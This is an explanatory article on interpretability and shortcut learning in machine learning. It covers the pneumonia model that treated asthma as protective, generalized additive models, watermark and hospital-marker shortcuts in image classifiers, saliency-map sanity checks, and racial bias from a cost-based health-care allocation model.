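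On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana's slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

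The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 records, the network scored only about 0.02 higher. Nobody could tell what the network had learned, but the team assumed it had picked up the asthma pattern too, and chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression also treated asthma as protective, but the researchers could see its asthma coefficient and change it.

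The researchers could also have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. If hospitals also gave pregnant women with pneumonia aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and doctors who followed it would have sent those women home.

This caution seems to have reduced accuracy very little. Cooper and colleagues counted how many patients died among those each model predicted would survive, the error that matters when sending people home. The eight models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

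### Right as a forecast, dangerous as a guide to admission

Asthma affects the risk of death by two routes:

- asthma → death (raises the risk)
- asthma → early, intensive treatment → death (lowers the risk)

Hospital records show only the combined effect of asthma and the intensive care that asthma patients receive, and in these records the care lowered the risk of death by more than asthma raised it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11% of pneumonia patients in general die in hospital, that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care, and that 25% of asthma patients would die at home. A model that predicts 8% for asthma patients is right as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because of this prediction, they lose the treatment that kept their death rate low, and 25% of them die.

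Caruana therefore considers the model good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under existing care. He thinks it needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions, because the hospital is deciding what that care should be.

In this diagram, treatment is a mediator rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to treatment, which in turn affects the risk of death. If someone instead asks how intensive care affects patients, asthma is a confounder, because it influences both who receives that care and who dies.

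Cooper and colleagues had records only for patients admitted to hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledged this general weakness and explained that they could not ethically test the assumption by sending patients home at random. The asthma rule revealed a specific group for whom the assumption could be fatal.

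*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added an input for treatment and retrained the model, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. They would need records of which treatment each patient received, and enough asthma patients who had received ordinary care. Such patients may be scarce if hospitals sent nearly all patients with asthma to intensive care.

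### How a generalized additive model works

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. In logistic regression these curves are all straight lines, but in a GAM they can bend.

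To make a prediction, the software reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to the baseline. In the pneumonia model the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. An age of 86 contributes +0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C contributes at least +1. If the other contributions are zero, the total is at least −0.85, a risk of at least 30%. For a patient under 50, whose age contributes −0.27, the same fever gives a risk of at least 19%.

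The fever adds the same amount to the log-odds at any age, so a single graph shows how the model uses temperature for every patient. In a neural network, the effect of temperature could depend on all the other inputs. The height of a curve is also an attribution, measured from the average over the training patients. In a purely additive model, it equals the Shapley value. The curve gives more information than the attribution alone because it also shows how a different temperature would change the output.

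Some effects depend on two inputs together, so Caruana and colleagues used an extended version that first fits the single-input curves and then adds terms for the pairs of inputs that best explain the remaining errors. Each pair appears as a heat map. One pair term would be enough for the earlier example of a town whose electricity demand rises especially on hot weekdays. But pair terms could not reproduce an extra 24 MW that appears only on hot weekday evenings, because that effect depends on three inputs.

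Wala proposes a GAM that would predict water demand from temperature, time of day and past use. An engineer could check the temperature curve against experience before the utility relied on the forecasts.

### What the curves revealed

The new pneumonia model had 46 single-input curves and 10 pair terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the model was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s, so the opaque model no longer had an accuracy advantage, at least on these data.

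The asthma pattern was still there, and the curves showed others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, this was because these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana's slides give a history of heart disease as another example.

The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip above 100. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump. The dip is probably due to chance, because very few patients were that old. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that boosted trees and random forests trained on the same data show the same odd behaviour at high ages, but that it is harder to detect in them.

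The heart-rate curve revealed that the database had stored every normal or missing heart rate as zero. The value was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

The model's negative score for asthma looked suspicious, but it took medical knowledge to identify the error. If asthma really did protect people against dying of pneumonia, and hospitals treated everyone alike, the records could look the same and the model would give asthma the same score. Doctors could tell the difference because they knew what asthma does to the lungs and how hospitals respond to it, neither of which was among the model's 46 inputs. Even the accepted explanation depends on this knowledge, since Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. They recommend investigating the effects of chest pain and chronic lung disease further before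 anyone changes the model.

This way of finding errors can miss some, because a doctor who questions a curve that contradicts medical knowledge may still accept a plausible one that also reflects how hospitals treat people. Caruana and colleagues warn that their readable models still describe correlations, and that adding or removing correlated inputs would change the curves. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds additive models out of simple rules, similarly advises in its impact statement against treating the learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

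Experts who find an error can correct the curve directly. The training software centres each curve so that its average contribution is zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes edits to a pneumonia GAM that removed the effect of asthma and smoothed the steep rise in risk between ages 81 and 87. It calls the asthma edit conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. But experts cannot estimate the size of that increase from inpatient records, so they need another source for it if they redraw the curve.

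Caruana advises against deleting the asthma input before training, because developers then cannot see the problem and will find it harder to correct. The model could still learn part of the same effect from other inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models like this one for high-stakes decisions, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterward.

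Rudin argues in part that an explanation simpler than the original model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which cases. Even an explanation that produces the same outputs may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. It may have depended only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

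This objection applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which approximate the original model with a simpler one. It applies less to SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores mislead mainly when people think they measure something else.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. The evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and then processing the data again. Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset often permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to read.

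*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) points out that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with different or even contradictory curves. A curve can therefore describe its model exactly and still misrepresent the data.

Researchers could have tested the neural network post hoc by switching the asthma input on and off and seeing that the predicted risk was lower with it on, but this would only have confirmed a suspicion they already had from the rule. With a GAM, a doctor can look through all the curves without knowing in advance what to look for. Post hoc SHAP scores for many patients might also have revealed the problem, but less reliably, because an input can have an effect even when its score is near zero.

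### Where additive models fall short

GAMs need inputs that mean something on their own, such as temperature. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Caruana concedes in his slides that GAMs do not work as well as deep neural networks on pixels and speech.

For images, Rudin proposes a different kind of readable model. One such network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and classifies the picture by adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that it is roughly as accurate as the original opaque networks. It is less transparent than a curve, though, because people can see which parts the network matched but not what made them similar.

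A model can be too large to review carefully even when every input has a clear meaning. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. At that size, people read even an inherently interpretable model through a short list of attributions, although the scores are actual parts of the model's calculation.

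Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that current GAMs often learn pair terms too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pair terms.

Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using readable models. The evidence mostly concerns tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per input. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared recent GAMs with black-box models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe those results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. Their own study tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers,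 the best were Explainable Boosting Machines, a modern kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best. These results help a developer choose between readable models, but they do not measure how much accuracy is lost by avoiding opaque ones.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) did include both kinds, on 51 datasets. Pre-trained models known as foundation models did best on the smaller datasets, and combinations of several kinds of model did best across the benchmark. People cannot read either of these the way they can read a GAM.

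This suggests that insisting on a readable model still reduces accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much. The benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, which depends on how often a model beats the others and not on the margin, so a model that won by a tiny margin on every dataset would have a very high rating. TabArena also leaves out data in which the order of events matters, so it provides little evidence about forecasting electricity or water demand.

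The size of the gap probably depends on the problem. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Other interpretable designs may narrow the gap. On some datasets, *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched all the black-box models it was compared with, though it performed slightly worse than boosted trees and random forests on another.

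Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. The milder rule suits the present evidence better, because average results across public datasets don't show how much accuracy, if any, a utility or hospital would lose by using an interpretable model on its own data. Losing 0.01 in AUC may be acceptable if it helps find the next error like the asthma rule before it affects a patient, but someone has to measure the loss before making that judgment.

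## Image classifiers that relied on hospital markings and watermarks

GAMs work poorly on images, so developers usually check image classifiers with saliency maps, which are attributions displayed as images showing which pixels mattered. These maps have revealed shortcuts that good test results had hidden. Tests miss a shortcut when the test images come from the same collection as the training images, because a marking that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.

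Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

### Horses and a copyright watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network pretrained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in each part of a picture and passes the summary to a linear model.

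The network and the older classifier did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. The network scored much higher over all 20 categories, with 72.1% against 60.0%.

The researchers drew saliency maps using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the classifier's output, dividing each score among the inputs that produced it in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. The network's maps marked the horse and rider. On some pictures, the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

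Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled the car a horse.

The 80.5% figure comes from the benchmark's own test pictures, which carry the same watermark, and the researchers expected the classifier to do badly on horses photographed elsewhere. Many of the benchmark's other horse pictures show riding competitions, where the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles. It might therefore have failed to recognize a horse in an empty field even if no picture had carried a watermark.

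Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is slow, so the team also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person has only a few groups to check. It found four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and the watermark in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

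SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded other pictures by repeating their edge pixels. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

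### Pneumonia detectors that could identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

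A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems. Its AUC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

Much of the first figure came from telling the hospitals apart. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined data were from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the other X-rays were from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any image, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the combined network scored about the same as a network trained there alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). The fall at Indiana therefore seems to come more from losing the advantage of telling hospitals apart than from getting worse at finding pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, so its figures are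 imprecise.

The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps were brightest in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, though. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

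These heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals, so they show that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
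|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the sites where it was trained. As the rates diverged, its results improved at the training sites and got worse at Indiana. This is stronger evidence than any heatmap that the networks relied on the hospital as a confounder, because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease themselves.

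Training a separate model for each hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. A network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

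### COVID-19 detectors, text markers and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The positive examples were 408 images from a public collection, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative examples came from NIH's archive of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly.

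The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from their own source and poorly on the other dataset, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop, but found the same gap when they used simpler models and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

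The saliency maps averaged integrated gradients over many baselines, as GradientSHAP does, using COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that label left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. In COVID-positive images, the maps often marked the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the frame.

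The researchers confirmed these suspicions by editing the X-rays. In one pair, putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds for the positive image by nearly 280. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the frame multiplied the odds by about 700. To check whether any edit would change the odds this much, the team also moved 1,000 random patches of the same size in each test, and hardly any had as large an effect.

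### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

In all three cases, researchers suspected a problem from the maps and confirmed it with a further experiment. A map alone is less reliable, and some kinds of map hardly depend on the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers the researchers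 randomized.

The positive and negative scores from integrated gradients were soon unrelated to the original ones, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the photograph remains visible even if the slopes are meaningless.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated-gradients maps traced the shapes of handwritten digits so clearly that an analyst might have accepted them as sensible explanations. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without training or a model, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

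*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the 2018 results depended on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to mark, whether or not the network has learned anything, so a convincing map of a single object is weak evidence about the model. The study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked that object, and their maps looked different for trained and scrambled networks. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the 2018 results suggest.

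### Experiments with planted shortcuts

A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data knows what a good explanation should reveal. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests and trained a network to tell the animals apart. When shown only the backgrounds, the network predicted the paired animal 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The attributions correctly emphasised the background.

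The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Median ratings for the three attribution methods tested were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 when it had been trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the attribution maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not mark what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong, and users can't detect a shortcut that way while it still produces correct predictions.

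Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category of images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed the network's answer to that category more than 85% of the time.

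Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Different participants saw different explanations:

- **SmoothGrad**, an attribution method.
- **TCAV**, a concept-based method. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and the software estimates how much the network's answer depends on it.
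- **Influential examples**, the training images that most affected the prediction.
- **No explanation**, only the model's predictions.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered people's ratings of the faulty model from 4 to 3, meaning they hesitated but did not reject it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. The participants judged a dog classifier before its release, so the result may not apply to clinicians using a biased model on patients.

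The saliency maps also gave false alarms, marking hospital tags that the network had ignored. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On dog pictures with a tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. Maps from networks that ignored the tag scored between 0.73 and 0.81. The maps may have marked the tags in both cases because tags have sharp, high-contrast edges. Someone looking at a map with a bright tag could not have told whether the network relied on it.

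### Why a heatmap can miss a shortcut

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of those pixels the model used. If a map marks the lungs on a chest X-ray, the network may have responded to the cloudy patches a radiologist would look for, or to the image's sharpness, which varies between scanners. The map can look the same in both cases, and a radiologist would probably approve of it.

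Tags and watermarks are relatively easy to find because they appear where nothing medically relevant should be. Blur, contrast and image compression are harder to find because they affect large areas or the whole image rather than one spot. In the planted-shortcut experiments, every attribution method struggled to reveal the blurred background. TCAV also failed on blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

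Such diffuse shortcuts also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect a particular kind of shortcut. If one of these networks can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains the corresponding shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues paired positive images from one of those three, a Spanish collection, with negatives from another archive and found that networks still learned shortcuts. A finding of no shortcuts therefore applies only to the kinds tested and to the combination of data used.

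A map also cannot highlight something that is absent from the image, so an engineer who happens to inspect only X-rays without a hospital tag will never see the tag highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects a shortcut to compute attributions for images that contain it, and for the category it is supposed to indicate. This is good advice for confirming a suspected shortcut, but it doesn't help engineers discover one they don't already suspect.

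### Searching without a suspicion

Saliency maps may contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a saliency map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

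The classifier often succeeded even when the picture did not contain the shortcut, as long as it belonged to the affected category. This answers part of the 2022 criticism, because the maps carried evidence of the shortcut even where people could not see it. But the classifier learned from networks that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and sound, which an engineer checking a single hospital model does not have.

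SpRAy does not need examples of faulty networks. It is useful when a shortcut affects many pictures and leaves a similar pattern on their maps, as the watermark and the aeroplane margins did. If a shortcut left a different pattern each time, or none, the affected pictures would not form a group.

Counterfactual images, which are versions of an image altered to make the model give a different answer, can reveal diffuse differences that saliency maps miss. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays look like positive ones, and the reverse. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the alterations included most of what the detectors used. To measure the effect of any one alteration, the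 researchers still had to make it separately.

Testing on data from other sites can reveal a problem even if nobody knows what to look for. Such tests did not reproduce the high scores of either the pneumonia or the COVID-19 detectors. But they miss shortcuts that exist at every site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still look reliable. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may do well in many hospitals, yet miss untreated patients, the ones an emergency doctor needs to find.

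Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train the model not to use it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia detector trained so that its output would not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient front to back or back to front. It did better than an ordinary detector at outside hospitals. Developers can also screen the images before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a free tool that checks large collections of X-rays for problems such as unusual positioning or text, and suggests which images a person should review.

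*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the search for misleading cues. It maps how a vision model links concepts internally, then looks for concepts that the model relies on to recognise a category but that rarely appear with it in unbiased pictures. The method found spurious links for freight cars and hummingbirds in a widely used type of image model, without hand-labelled concepts. It depends on knowing what unbiased pictures look like, which is easier for hummingbirds than for X-rays or photographs of equipment, where an operator may have pictures from only one site.

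*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound, which is closer to the earlier example of the pump model that learned a portable sensor's background noise. The software collects explanations of which moments mattered in many recordings and looks for sounds that recur in them. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned to rely on four. The software clearly identified three of these and raised no false alarms. It reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. Wind lasts through a recording much as blur spreads across a picture, so diffuse cues seem to be harder to identify in audio too.

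### Inspecting products, roads and tunnels

Factories often inspect products with anomaly detectors, which learn what normal items look like and flag anything unusual. These models need no labelled examples of defects, which is useful where defects are rare. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanations based on layer-wise relevance propagation to show that such models also rely on shortcuts. In industrial inspection, it found a strategy that could cause a detector to systematically miss many kinds of manufacturing defects.

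In infrastructure inspection, two studies used heatmaps mainly to build confidence in a model. *Automatic Classification and Segmentation of Tunnel Cracks Based on Deep Learning* (2025) describes one network that sorts photographs of tunnel linings into cracked and sound, and another that outlines the cracks. It uses heatmaps to make the second network less of a black box and "build trust" in it. *Self-Supervised Multi-Scale Transformer with Attention-Guided Fusion for Efficient Crack Detection* (2025) presents attention maps from a road-inspection network on sample images. The attention is concentrated on the cracks rather than on shadows or surface texture.

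A map that traces the crack is a good sign, but weak evidence. A crack is a thin dark line, which is what an edge detector marks, so the map could trace it without depending much on what the network had learned. Scrambling the network's weights and redrawing the maps would help settle whether this is the case.

Testing the classifier on misleading photographs would also help. Suppose inspectors put a chalk mark beside every crack they find, and the training photographs of cracked linings include these marks. An engineer could add chalk to pictures of sound linings and remove it from pictures of cracked ones, then see whether the classifier's outputs changed. A classifier that had learned to rely on chalk would do well on the original photographs but miss cracks that no inspector had found yet.

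## A health-care allocation model that was biased without using race

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need one most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one of the largest products favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients, although race was not among its inputs. The paper did not name the product, but Becker's Hospital Review, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Optum sold it.

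Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, all of them insured. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile to the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health, whereas outsiders who study commercial algorithms can usually see only the outputs.

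### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

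The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, yet their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Judged by scores and selection counts alone, the software seemed, if anything, to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold.

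### Cost as a proxy label

The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. They trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Spending was a proxy label, a measurable substitute for the quantity of interest, which here was the need for care.

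The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than for white patients with the same specific illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimates how sick Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending is lower because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently.

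Cost was a defensible choice because the programmes exist partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and insurance claims record costs precisely. But the hospital needed to answer a causal question, which was which patients would benefit most from extra care. The industry replaced that question with who would need the most care, and then with who would cost the most. The study exposed the second substitution but not the first, since nobody tested whether the programme helps the sickest patients most.

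The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's records, again without race, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
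| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at identifying patients with high costs, which could matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

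The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

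### What attribution would have shown

Shapley values for this algorithm would probably have ranked past costs and serious diagnoses highest. Race would have had no score, because it was not an input. These attributions would have been correct, since past spending does predict future spending. But an attribution divides the model's output among its inputs, so it cannot show whether cost was the right thing to predict.

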